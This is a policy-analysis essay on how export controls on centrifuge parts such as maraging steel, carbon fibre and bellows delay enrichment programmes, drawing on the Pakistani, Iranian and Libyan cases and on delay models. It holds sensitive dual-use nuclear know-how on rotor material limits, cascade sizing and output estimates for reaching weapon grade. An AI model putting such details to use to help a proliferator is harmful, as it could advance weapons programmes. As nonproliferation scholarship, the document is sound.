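# How long component controls delay a determined state's uranium enrichment programme

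## How a gas centrifuge works and which of its parts are controlled

Uranium enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily enough to sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons normally use about 90%. Uranium at 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Enrichment plants usually use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238 in a gas. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapon material.

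Since the 1970s, states that supply nuclear and industrial goods have tried to slow enrichment elsewhere by refusing to sell centrifuges and the materials and parts that go into them. They use export licensing, sanctions and diplomatic requests, known together as supplier controls. A buyer who is refused a shipment still has its drawings and engineers, so these controls can usually only delay a determined state. The length of the delay depends a good deal on the machine, because some of its parts have few makers and no quick substitute. Pakistan and Iran both faced these controls for decades, and both built on designs that the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, the British-German-Dutch enrichment company.

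### Separation, cascades and separative work

Uranium enters the centrifuge as uranium hexafluoride gas. Inside the rotor, a spinning tube, centrifugal force presses the gas against the wall and acts slightly more strongly on the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238. This leaves the gas nearer the axis a little richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation along the length of the tube multiplies the effect by carrying the lighter isotope towards one end and the heavier towards the other. The gas richer in uranium-235 leaves the machine as product, and the poorer gas leaves as waste.

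A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, and the flow through it is only milligrams per second. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, meaning that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is that many times higher in the product than in the waste. Operators therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow. Even with first-generation machines, 30 to 40 stages are enough to reach weapon-grade uranium. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, has a separation factor of at most 1.004 per stage, so it needs far more stages.

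Each centrifuge also holds very little gas, so a cascade adjusts quickly to a new task. Wood and colleagues estimated that operators could feed low-enriched product back into the same cascade and begin producing HEU within days. Once a plant is running, there is little time to stop its owner from changing its purpose, which is one reason suppliers care so much about the machines themselves.

Engineers rate centrifuges and plants in separative work units (SWU) per year. The SWU measures effort, and it takes account of both the quantity of uranium and how far the plant has shifted its composition. For a quantity of feed F that a plant splits into product P and waste W, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and w, the separative work is

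ΔU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

The formula, whose function V was derived by the physicist Paul Dirac, implies that most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium goes into enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel. At 3.5% enrichment, the cascade has already removed about four-fifths of the uranium-238 that came with each gram of uranium-235. Wood and colleagues calculated that a plant of 5,904 P-1 machines (Pakistan's first-generation centrifuge, with an aluminium rotor) could make a little over 90 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, after its owner had rearranged some of the cascades. With 3.5% uranium as feed, a third as many machines could make about the same amount.

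### Why the rotor's material matters

Dirac also derived an upper limit on the output of one centrifuge. The limit is proportional to the length of the rotor and to the fourth power of the speed at its rim. Real machines fall short of it, and their output grows with something closer to the square of the speed. A designer who wants more output from each machine must spin the rotor faster or make it longer.

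Speed runs into the strength of the wall. In a thin spinning tube, the tension in the wall equals the density of the material, ρ, multiplied by the square of the rim speed, v. The tube bursts when that tension reaches the material's tensile strength, σ. Setting the two equal gives, to a first approximation,

v(max) = √(σ/ρ).

The maximum rim speed depends on the ratio of the wall material's strength to its density, not on the wall's thickness. A thicker wall is stronger but heavier in the same proportion, so a manufacturer cannot raise the maximum speed by adding metal. Doubling the strength-to-density ratio raises the maximum speed by about 40%. For a rotor of the same length, this roughly doubles the output if output follows the square of the speed, and Dirac's limit rises fourfold.

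The choice of rotor material matters for export policy because it limits how fast the rotor can spin. High-strength aluminium is light and moderately strong. Maraging steel, a very strong nickel-alloy steel, is about three times as dense but strong enough to spin faster than aluminium. Carbon-fibre composite allows the fastest rotors because it is lighter than aluminium and can be stronger than the steel along the direction of its fibres. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, Urenco moved from early aluminium and steel models of 1 SWU a year or less to carbon-fibre machines approaching 100 SWU a year by 2004, though part of that gain came from making the machines longer.

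Long rotors have a different problem. They have natural bending frequencies, and a rotor can vibrate until it breaks if it stays at one of them too long while accelerating. One solution is to join several short tubes with bellows, thin flexible joints that damp the vibration as the rotor passes through the dangerous speeds. The Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe and his colleagues learned to do this in 1952 while working in the Soviet Union. Bellows spin with the tubes, so they also need a strong, light material. A state that uses aluminium tubes may therefore still need controlled steel. The IR-1, Iran's copy of the P-1, has aluminium rotor tubes but maraging-steel bellows.

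(Outsiders took some time to establish even that much. During 2003 and 2004, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, experts close to Urenco were still describing the P-1 as a machine without bellows.)

The rotor also needs a bearing that will last. American researchers gave up on centrifuges during the Second World War because they lacked bearings that were reliable at very high speed. Zippe mounted the rotor on a small pivot at the bottom and steadied the top with ring magnets, permanent magnets that hold the rotor in place without touching it and so with little friction. Pakistan and Iran differed in which of these parts they managed to make at home and how well they made them.

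### The IR-1, IR-2m and IR-6 compared

Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) lists the materials and estimated output of each Iranian model, and how many were in place in late May 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States bombed the plants. Iran then had 6,204 IR-1 machines at its main enrichment plant at Natanz. Each produced about 0.8 SWU a year, for a total of roughly 4,960 SWU. The last column of the table shows how many machines of each type would match that total.

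| Machine | Rotor assembly | SWU a year per machine | Machines needed for about 4,960 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Aluminium tubes, maraging-steel bellows | about 0.8 | 6,204 |
| IR-2m | Carbon fibre and maraging steel | 4–5 | about 990–1,240 |
| IR-6 | Carbon fibre, with metal bellows in at least some machines | 6–10 | about 500–830 |

These figures are not equally reliable. The IR-1 value comes from production data in reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. For the IR-2m, Iran Watch assumed the same capacity as the P-2, the Pakistani steel-rotor machine from which Iran developed it. The lower figure for the IR-6 is an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, while the upper one is a nominal Iranian claim. That claim may also count kilograms of uranium hexafluoride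 instead of uranium, which inflates the number by a factor of 1.47. If so, the claimed 10 SWU would be about 6.8, and matching the Natanz IR-1s would take about 730 machines.

Iran's past claims are a further reason to lean towards the lower end. It first put the IR-1 at 2 to 3 SWU a year, according to USIP's *Iran’s Centrifuges*, an explainer from the United States Institute of Peace, and the machine delivered 0.8. (The explainer draws on earlier work by Iran Watch, so where the two agree it is not independent confirmation.)

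Even on the cautious figures, newer machines had greatly increased Iran's enrichment capacity. IR-1s were about 40% of the centrifuges accumulating enriched uranium in May 2025, but by the ranges above they supplied only about a tenth of the separative work. Most of the rest came from machines containing carbon fibre. A state that cannot get carbon fibre or enough maraging steel for its rotors must therefore build, house and maintain several times as many centrifuges for the same output, and a larger plant is harder to hide. Even so, Wood and colleagues calculated that a few thousand P-1 machines, which have aluminium rotors, could enrich enough uranium for more than one weapon a year. Denying a state the better rotor materials slows its programme, but stopping it would require denying something that even the crudest centrifuge needs.

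### What the control lists cover

The main list of controlled items comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member states agree on common guidelines for nuclear and dual-use exports. It grew out of meetings that began in London in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device using foreign technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The guidelines do not bind members under international law. Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko explain in *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* that each government carries them out through its own export laws.

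The group adopted its first guidelines in September 1977, and the IAEA published them in February 1978. They came with a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The list, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for separating uranium isotopes, and its examples include whole "gas centrifuge assemblies". It does not separately mention rotor tubes, bellows or magnets, or the steel and aluminium from which a buyer might make them.

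Officials knew of the gap and called goods with both ordinary industrial and nuclear uses "grey areas". The NSG touched on these goods in its early meetings but agreed nothing, and it then held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British archives, attributes this to France's refusal to make inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities a condition of sale, and to the Carter administration turning its attention to plutonium reprocessing. Pakistan, meanwhile, was buying mainly dual-use goods.

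Britain tried another route in 1981 by proposing controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee, a separate body that interprets the export clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The committee added the centrifuge process to its own trigger list in February 1984, according to NTI's *Zangger Committee*. But its mandate covered only specially designed nuclear equipment, and Stewart judges the resulting measures rather limited.

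The dual-use list dates from 1992. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq was running a secret weapons programme and had put much of its effort into acquiring uncontrolled goods to make trigger-list items itself. Twenty-seven states met in Warsaw and adopted a list of about 65 dual-use items, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) announced on 3 April. A British minister told Parliament that July that the members intended to bring the arrangements into effect by the end of the year (Hansard, 1992). The members also aligned their trigger list with the more detailed Zangger list. Today's lists cover rotor tubes, bellows and magnetic suspension bearings as specially designed centrifuge parts, and include high-strength aluminium, maraging steel and carbon fibre among the dual-use goods.

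The timing of these controls affects any estimate of delay. The suppliers agreed a common dual-use list fourteen years after Pakistan had working centrifuges and about five years after Iran received its first drawings and parts. Before then, governments did refuse particular goods, but case by case and under national rules that varied widely.

In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 1696 that Iran suspend all enrichment-related activity. Resolution 1737, passed that December, required every state to withhold goods that could contribute to enrichment, which extended the prohibition well beyond the NSG's members. The Council's sanctions lapsed under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and returned in September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany invoked the agreement's provision for restoring them, although Russia and China dispute that step.

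### The two programmes in outline

Pakistan had working centrifuges about three years after Khan's return, while Iran took more than ten years to get from its first blueprints to a successful test of one machine. Iran may have been slower because it was refused goods or because its engineering was weaker, but the dates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Pakistan:

- **About 1972:** Pakistan decides to seek nuclear weapons. India's test in May 1974 gives the effort new urgency.
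- **1974–1975:** Khan passes Urenco designs to Pakistan and then returns home to run the enrichment programme.
- **1976–1978:** Buyers working for the programme collect dual-use goods in Europe. Britain notices in 1976 and later presses other suppliers to refuse. By 1978 Pakistan has functioning centrifuges.
- **By 1992:** Pakistan can produce between 9,000 and 15,000 SWU a year, on Western intelligence estimates that Nuclear Engineering International reports.
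- **1998:** Pakistan tests nuclear weapons.

Iran:

- **1985–1987:** Iran begins a secret centrifuge programme and obtains drawings and components from Khan's network.
- **Late 1990s:** Iran successfully tests an IR-1 and decides to expand the programme.
- **2002–2003:** An opposition group exposes the Natanz site in August 2002. Iran suspends enrichment in November 2003.
- **2006–2007:** Enrichment resumes in January 2006. A first cascade of 164 IR-1s is producing enriched uranium by April, and 18 cascades are at work by late 2007.
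- **2009–2015:** Iran tests the IR-2m and starts installing it at Natanz by February 2013. The 2015 agreement restricts production to the IR-1.
- **2019–2021:** Iran begins to breach the agreement in mid-2019, a year after the United States left it. In April 2021 it starts enriching to 60% with IR-4 and IR-6 machines.
- **June 2025:** Israeli and American strikes destroy or badly damage Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran had by then about 440 kg of 60% uranium, a stock whose fate remains uncertain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).
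- **2026:** A new war begins on 28 February and brings further strikes on nuclear sites. In November inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites, and the IAEA does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan, as CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) relates.

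## How losing a supplier turns into delay

Losing a supplier delays a programme only if finding a replacement takes longer than the programme can manage without one. The state may not need the part for another two years, or may have enough in stock to keep going while it looks for another source. Estimating the delay that supplier controls caused in Pakistan or Iran therefore requires comparing these two periods.

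### What a state can do after a refusal

A state that can no longer buy a part from its usual supplier can find another seller, buy the material or machine tool needed to make the part at home, redesign the machine so that it no longer needs the part, or wait. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that controls will not work if the state can readily make the item itself, find an uncontrolled source or develop an alternative.

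Finding another seller is often the quickest option, and how quick depends on how well suppliers cooperate. When the NSG's members adopted their dual-use list, they also agreed to tell one another which licences they refused and not to undercut those refusals. A buyer can still turn to a country outside the group, or to one that enforces its rules badly. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) reviewed the network through which Khan sold centrifuge technology to other states, and found that Malaysia and South Africa had not adequately implemented their export controls. Blackford still took the network as a sign that controls had partly worked. Without them, Iran and Libya might have bought from established suppliers, none of which had exported a complete enrichment plant since the 1970s.

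The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) describes how export controls leave a buyer with worse options even when enforcement is patchy. Finding an unscrupulous seller takes effort and money, and that seller may have only small quantities and may not provide spare parts or technical help. The buyer may have to fall back on a more expensive production method. Each illicit deal also risks exposing the programme to the governments trying to stop it.

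If every seller refuses to supply a part, a state can try to make it at home, as Iraq did before 1991, though this takes longer than buying it. The 1993 study noted that states can often build the specialised equipment for producing nuclear material with machine tools that also have civilian uses. A state that makes the part itself still depends on imports for what it needs to make it. Suppliers can try refusing those imports too, but the further up the supply chain they go, the more ordinary customers they have to inconvenience.

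Redesign can mean a different rotor material or a different enrichment process. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, South Africa devised a process that relied less on imports, though it still had clandestine foreign help. The new design needs testing and may perform worse than the old one. Waiting requires the least effort. The state runs down its stock and hopes that a supplier changes its mind. A state that lacks the engineers or money for anything else has little choice but to wait.

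Most states that lose a supplier would try several alternatives at once, and the shortage would last until the first one worked. A control that blocks nine sellers out of ten may therefore add only the time it takes to find the tenth. The delay is longer when all the alternatives are slow, as they are for a chokepoint, an input with few suppliers and no quick substitute. In a December 1993 background paper, the Office of Technology Assessment recommended choosing targets in much the same way. It favoured controlling steps that a state would take a long time to master without outside help, and considered steps that use widely available equipment and know-how poor candidates.

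### The delay from one part

For a single part, the delay is

delay = max(0, T − L − C).

T is the time from the supplier's refusal until the state has an adequate substitute. L is the time from the refusal until the programme needs the part, and C is the number of years the existing stock will last after that. The programme can continue until L + C, so if the substitute arrives later, the delay is T − (L + C). If it arrives earlier, the delay is zero, because a state gains nothing from having a part before it needs it.

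The following figures are invented. They describe a state that loses its suppliers of steel, magnets and composites on the same day.

| Part | T: years to a substitute | L: years until needed | C: years of stock | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Magnets | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Composites | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The state needs steel in year 2, runs out in year 3 and has a substitute in year 6, so the shortage delays it by three years. Its magnets would last until year 3, but it has a substitute by year 2, so the magnet control causes no delay even if suppliers refuse every order.

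Suppliers have most influence over T, but L and C can matter just as much. A late refusal causes a longer delay than an early one only if it comes as a surprise. Suppose the suppliers refuse the steel two years later, when the programme needs it. L is then zero, and the delay is five years instead of three. If the state had expected the refusal and used those two years to build up four years' worth of steel, the delay would be only two years.

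L also has to be the date when the programme would actually have needed the part, which may be later than the planned date. If trouble with the bearings postpones the need for steel from year 2 to year 5, the steel control causes no delay (6 − 5 − 1 = 0). An analyst who used the official plan would attribute three years of delay to the control, when the bearings would have caused that delay anyway.

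Nobody knows T in advance, and using its average can understate the delay. If the magnets have a three-quarters chance of taking one year to replace and a one-quarter chance of taking five, the average is two years, for which the formula gives a delay of zero. But in the five-year case the magnets arrive two years late, so the expected delay from magnets alone is half a year. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015) studied this kind of problem for whole weapons projects in *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, with one side trying to shorten the expected duration and the other to lengthen it.

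### When several parts are missing

If the state looks for all three substitutes in parallel, the programme waits only for the slowest. It loses three years, rather than the four and a half that the last column adds up to. The composites are ready some time before the steel arrives.

It is hard to say how much each control contributed to the delay. Without the control on composites, the programme would still have lost three years, whereas without the control on steel it would have lost one and a half. The steel control therefore added a year and a half to the delay the others would have caused, and neither of the others added anything to the delay from steel. A government that adds up a separate delay for each control will overstate their combined effect.

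Delays add up when shortages come one after another. If the state runs into the composite shortage only after solving the steel one, and then has two years before it needs composites and half a year of stock, it loses three years to steel and another one and a half to composites. The delay is longer if suppliers refuse everything on the first day and the state has only one team to work on substitutes. Even without counting the magnets, a team that spends six years on steel and then four on composites delivers the composites in year 10, seven and a half years late. Starting with composites would save only half a year. The delay can therefore depend more on how many engineers the state has than on how many goods its suppliers refuse.

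Project planners use a general version of this reasoning. They draw a project as a network of tasks, some of which have to finish before others can start. The longest chain through the network, the critical path, determines when the project ends. A task off that path has slack, which is the time it can slip without holding up anything else. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, used such networks to study how outsiders could best delay a weapons programme. The best targets are not always on the critical path, although military planners to whom they presented the problem typically assumed they were. In their simplest example, holding up any one critical task by two weeks delays the project by two weeks, while holding up a non-critical task by six weeks, when it has two weeks of slack, delays the project by four. Slack here corresponds to L + C in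 the formula.

Their model also lets the state respond. Once it sees which tasks the outsiders have delayed, it can put extra resources into some of them or switch to another enrichment technology, so the outsiders have to anticipate this when they choose. An earlier mathematical paper, *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005), contains a case in which the state has just enough resources to speed up all but one of its final tasks. The project finishes late if the outsiders delay all of those tasks, but if they miss even one, the state can make up the lost time on the rest. So the zero for magnets in the invented example may be slightly too low, because replacing the magnets still uses engineers and money that the state could otherwise have used to get its steel sooner.

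These models can guide reasoning about delay, but they are not evidence of how much delay any real control caused. They assume that outsiders know the programme's tasks and how long each refusal would delay them, which licensing officials rarely know.

### Later, slower, weaker or more expensive

People who say that controls "slowed" a programme may mean any of four things: the programme reached its first success later, its plant started on time but grew more slowly, each machine produced less because the state had to use a poorer material, or the programme kept to its timetable but cost more.

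Another hypothetical programme helps separate them. It plans to start its first machines in year 2 and then add 1,000 a year, each rated at 4 SWU a year.

| Effect of the control | First machines | Machines added a year | SWU a year per machine | Plant reaches 2,000 SWU a year | Plant reaches 20,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 2 | 1,000 | 4 | year 2.5 | year 7 |
| Later first success | year 5 | 1,000 | 4 | year 5.5 | year 10 |
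| Slower growth | year 2 | 500 | 4 | year 3 | year 12 |
| Lower output per machine | year 2 | 1,000 | 2 | year 3 | year 12 |
| Higher cost | year 2 | 1,000 | 4 | year 2.5 | year 7 |

The best control depends on whether the suppliers most want to delay a small plant or a large one. Postponing the state's first success delays either plant by three years. Slowing its growth delays a small plant by only six months but a large one by five years. An observer who looked only at when the first machines ran would wrongly conclude that a control on growth had failed.

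A single refusal can have more than one of these effects. A stock that would last a test programme for years may last a full plant only months, so C shrinks as the plant grows. If the programme in the table had only enough steel for 500 rotors, it would reach 2,000 SWU a year on schedule and then stop growing until it found a substitute.

One effect can also turn into another. A state that makes up for weak machines by building more of them, as Iran did with the IR-1, pays more instead of producing less. Higher costs cause no delay if the state can afford them. If its budget is fixed, it has to take the money from something else, which may then be delayed.

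### Delayed or denied

Licensing officials use "denial" to mean the refusal of a single application, which is only the first step in the process described above. The Office of Technology Assessment put the value of licences that the US Commerce Department denied in 1992, under export controls of every kind, at about 0.1% of American exports. That figure does not measure how much time any buyer lost.

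Denying a state the capability itself would mean keeping it from enriching uranium for as long as it wanted to, so T in the formula would have to be infinite, or at least longer than the state stayed determined. Officials did not usually claim that controls could do this. According to the 1994 report to Congress, which was then considering renewing the main export control law, controls were unlikely to stop a determined state in the long run. Their purpose was to make weapons more expensive and harder to produce, which would give other policies more time. The 1993 study held that the most effective long-term measure was to convince states that they were better off without such weapons.

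Controls can block one route to a nuclear weapon without stopping a state from taking another. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Pakistan had to abandon its efforts to produce plutonium when foreign assistance ended, but it went on enriching uranium with the help of theft, smuggling and the black market. The agency wrote in its background paper that controls can keep states off "the easiest or most direct routes" but cannot block the spread of general technological capability.

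A delay can become a denial if the state changes its mind while it is waiting. The 1994 report suggested that refusals of foreign technology had probably helped to slow the Argentine and Brazilian programmes until they were ready to join the non-proliferation regime. It also argued that without controls South Africa might have built dozens of nuclear weapons instead of six, and might then have been less willing to give them up, and that Iraq might have had a weapon before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. On this account, controls slowed the growth of South Africa's arsenal and delayed Iraq's first weapon. These conjectures are plausible enough, but the agency gave no timetable for what would have happened without the controls, and in the same passage it judged the cost and delay "probably impossible to quantify".

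A delay is useful only if other governments learn of the programme early enough to use the time for diplomacy. Blackford doubted that controls always slow a programme for long enough, and pointed out that Iran and Libya, both under IAEA safeguards, came close to acquiring production-scale enrichment plants before the outside world found out and could respond.

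## High-strength steel and bellows

Pakistan ran steel-rotor centrifuges in large numbers despite supplier controls on maraging steel, and by 2025 Iran had installed thousands of centrifuges of a type that has steel bellows. The steel still looks like a good target for controls because few firms make the best grades. A P-2 needs it for the whole rotor, while a P-1 has aluminium tubes and needs it only for the bellows. A state that turns to carbon fibre may manage the tubes but still struggle with the bellows.

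### Why few firms make them

A rotor fails at its weakest point, so steel that is very strong on average is of little use if its strength varies from piece to piece or it contains small flaws. Burkhard and Albright write in *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* (Institute for Science and International Security, July 2022) that many countries have failed to master maraging steel, particularly at the quality that Iran's advanced centrifuges require.

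Bellows are even harder to make. They must be thin enough to bend, yet carry much the same load as the tubes and resist corrosion by uranium hexafluoride. One bad bellows can wreck a machine, so a workshop that gets nearly all of them right may still not be good enough. If each machine had three bellows and 1% of all bellows were faulty, a cascade of 164 machines would contain about five bad ones. A designer can avoid the problem by using a single short tube, which needs no bellows, but each machine then separates less.

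Neither product has many buyers. Finished bellows of this kind are useful only to centrifuge builders, while the number of other uses for the steel depends on its grade. In August 1987 General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, told the American diplomat Michael Armacost that maraging steel could be "used for 20 or more different things". Armacost thought the grade Pakistan had been trying to buy had only one apparent use, in a gas centrifuge. Declassified cables in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) record the exchange. Both men could have been right, since weaker grades have ordinary industrial uses. A steelmaker has little reason to start producing the centrifuge grade for so few customers, and an order for it from an unfamiliar company attracts attention.

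### Pakistan: imported steel and claims of home production

According to *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021), Pakistan developed the P-1 from a Dutch design and the P-2 from a German one, in which both the tubes and the bellows were maraging steel. Pakistan later used both machines widely, so it must have obtained a good deal of the steel, though the best-documented attempt to buy some failed.

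In November 1986 Arshad Pervez, a Pakistan-born businessman in Toronto, began trying to buy about $250,000 worth of maraging steel in the United States. He spent more than six months on it and allegedly haggled over the bribe he would pay for an export licence. *Plot to Buy Steel for A-Arms Alleged* (Los Angeles Times, 1987), published after his arrest in July 1987, reported that the officials he was dealing with were undercover customs agents. In December a jury convicted him of conspiracy and of making false statements about the steel's end use, among other charges, but not of bribery. He later won a retrial and settled the case by pleading no contest to a single charge concerning another metal, beryllium. The State Department's intelligence bureau linked the steel order directly to Khan Research Laboratories, which ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme.

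Pervez wanted raw bars of maraging steel. In a July 1987 cable meant for other supplier governments, the State Department explained that international controls specifically covered maraging-steel tubes, while bars needed a licence only if the exporter had reason to know they were for enrichment. Someone in Pakistan presumably expected to turn the bars into centrifuge parts, which suggests that by 1987 Pakistan could shape the steel, or thought it could, but still wanted foreign metal. If so, this was upstream dependence, meaning continued reliance on imported material for a part made at home.

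The evidence that Pakistan later made the steel itself is weaker. Court exhibits and government cables document Pervez's failed attempt to import the steel. Home production is mainly inferred from the number of P-2s Pakistan ran, which would have required a reliable source. But that source could have been purchases that nobody caught, or a stock built up before suppliers paid attention to raw bars. Even if a Pakistani steelworks did produce some maraging steel, it might not have been the grade that a rotor needs. Pakistan probably made finished rotor parts itself, and it may also have made rotor-grade steel, but that is unproven.

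The steel control probably did little to delay Pakistan's first highly enriched uranium. At the same August meeting, Armacost told Zia that, according to American information, Pakistan's main enrichment plant, at Kahuta, had already enriched uranium above 90%. Zia laughed this off, but if the information was right, Pakistan had reached weapon grade while its agents were still trying to buy the steel. The control may have slowed the plant's later growth by limiting how many P-2s Pakistan could build. The Pervez order failed after eight months, but Pakistan may have had other orders under way or enough steel in stock to continue.

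It also cost the buyers money, though the trial evidence suggests not very much. Early in 1987 Inam ul-Haq, the Pakistani businessman behind the order, wrote to Pervez that he had lost nearly $15,000 on the deal and that they could make up their losses on other items. The exposure was more serious, because the State Department sent details of this and other smuggling cases to its embassies so that supplier governments could tighten their own controls, and those governments responded favourably.

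### Libya's order for 10,000 steel-rotor machines

Khan's network had more trouble when it tried to get steel rotors made outside Pakistan. Libya told American investigators that it had ordered 10,000 P-2s from the network. Each machine had roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Drawing on a report by the Institute for Science and International Security, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in October 2004 that investigators had identified about half a dozen important workshops the network used in several countries. One of them, a Malaysian company called SCOPE, had a contract for thousands of each of 14 aluminium components, or up to about 15% of all the parts Libya wanted.

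SCOPE did not make the maraging-steel parts, which make up most of the rotating assembly in a P-2 centrifuge. Investigators could not say who was going to make the steel rotor and bellows, or whether the network had hired anyone to do so. The network seemed to have had trouble finding a workshop. It also planned a factory in Libya to make more centrifuges after the first 10,000, which might also have had to make any parts for the original order that no outside workshop could.

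This order is useful evidence because it included both aluminium and steel parts, with the same customer paying and the same middlemen looking for workshops. The middlemen found a company for the aluminium components, but nobody could name one for the steel rotor. A lack of money or criminal contacts would have affected both.

Other explanations are possible. The investigators wrote within a year of Libya's decision to give up its weapons programme and may have missed a well-hidden contractor, or the network may have been leaving the hardest parts until last. It is also unclear how much the controls contributed to the difficulty. The network's workshops typically imported their metal, so a company willing to make steel rotors needed both the skill and the steel, and supplier controls directly restricted only the steel.

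The lack of rotors would have delayed Libya's programme, since a P-2 cannot work without one. The programme ended before the missing parts could hold up a working plant, so nobody can say how long the delay would have been. Pakistan could not easily have supplied the missing parts from its own stock. The network had secretly sold Iran components for about 500 P-1s that Pakistan had retired, but P-2s left Pakistan in much smaller numbers. Libya received two as samples, and one lacked the coating needed to protect it from uranium hexafluoride.

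### Iran: a little steel in the IR-1 and an attempt to use less

Iran first needed the steel for the bellows of the IR-1. Between 1985 and 2002 it imported about 2,000 centrifuge components and some partly assembled units, and it reportedly bought maraging steel. Each machine needed only a small amount, so a modest supply was enough for many machines. Difficulty in making bellows may have contributed to the slow start in the 1990s, but a shortage of steel did not later keep Iran from building the IR-1 on a large scale, and it had installed more than 18,000 by November 2013.

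An Iranian contractor who worked from the P-2 drawings told the IAEA in 2004 that he had simplified the design because Iran's production capacity was limited. He replaced the steel rotor with a single short tube of carbon fibre, which removed the need for steel tubes and bellows. Iran tested two machines of this kind, the IR-2 and IR-3, in 2008. They spun more slowly than a full P-2 and so produced less, and neither went beyond small test cascades.

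In early 2009 Iran began testing two longer machines. As far as Voûte and Lincy could tell, these differed only in their bellows, which were steel in the IR-2m and carbon fibre in the IR-4.

| Machine | Rotor tubes | Bellows |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Aluminium | Maraging steel |
| P-2 | Maraging steel | Maraging steel |
| IR-2 and IR-3 | One short carbon-fibre tube | None |
| IR-2m | Carbon fibre | Maraging steel |
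| IR-4 | Carbon fibre | Carbon fibre |
| IR-6 | Carbon fibre | First declared as carbon fibre; metal under test from 2021 |

Comparing the IR-2m and IR-4 therefore shows roughly what a programme loses by doing without steel bellows. Iran had a full pilot cascade of 164 IR-2ms in place in October 2011. The IAEA counted the same number of IR-4s two years later, by which time Iran had also installed six large cascades of IR-2ms at its main plant. The two machines differ less in output. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) estimates that in a large cascade an IR-2m produces about 3.67 SWU a year and an IR-4 about 3.3, or roughly 10% less.

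Iran may have prioritised the IR-2m for other reasons, and the output estimates are quite uncertain. But both comparisons agree with the institute's judgement that carbon-fibre bellows are much harder to make than steel ones. The institute believes that Iran developed them because it had trouble getting maraging steel. If so, the control on steel pushed Iran towards a bellows that took longer to bring into use and may have made each machine a little less productive.

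By 2021, however, the shortage appeared to affect the IR-2m, the machine with steel bellows, more. Iran was adding IR-4s and IR-6s but had about as many IR-2ms as in 2013. The institute suggested that Iran had been unable to obtain enough tightly controlled material for the IR-2m. Burkhard and Albright noted that Iran had made no IR-2ms for years, which had led to speculation that maraging steel was the bottleneck.

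Diplomacy accounts for much of that gap, because the 2015 agreement and the interim deal before it restricted advanced centrifuges until Iran began its breaches in mid-2019. In August 2022 Iran announced six more cascades of IR-2ms, or about 1,000 machines. If those machines were new, the steel shortage could have delayed the IR-2m's expansion by at most about three years after the breaches began. The actual delay from the shortage was probably shorter, because sabotage also damaged Iran's centrifuge factories in 2020 and 2021. Iran could build its other advanced machines in the meantime, so the shortage delayed the plant as a whole less than it delayed the IR-2m.

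### The return to metal bellows in the IR-6

Iran originally declared that the IR-6 had carbon-fibre bellows. In February 2021 the IAEA (2021) reported that its inspectors had verified on 23 January that Iran was manufacturing metal bellows for the IR-6, for testing, and planned to reinforce them with carbon fibre. Iran's atomic energy organisation also showed metal bellows in a video that year.

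Burkhard and Albright took this as a sign of renewed interest in maraging steel, which they considered the most logical metal for the purpose, though the IAEA had said only "metal". They also cited the translation of a British textbook on maraging steels by two Iranian researchers, one of whom later headed a research institute of the atomic energy organisation. The announcement of the translation, in March 2021, stressed nuclear uses that the original book had not presented as a main application. The translation adds a little support, but the book's table of contents does not cover how to manufacture the steel, and universities translate textbooks for many reasons. The inspectors' observation is much stronger evidence.

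As late as November 2021, Voûte and Lincy thought Iran unlikely to go back to inferior materials after using carbon fibre in the IR-2m and IR-4, and they assumed that the IR-6 had carbon-fibre bellows. They took it that a material better for tubes would also be better for bellows, which Iran's engineers evidently doubted. Iran Watch, which had published their report, later noted the IAEA's finding in its table of centrifuges.

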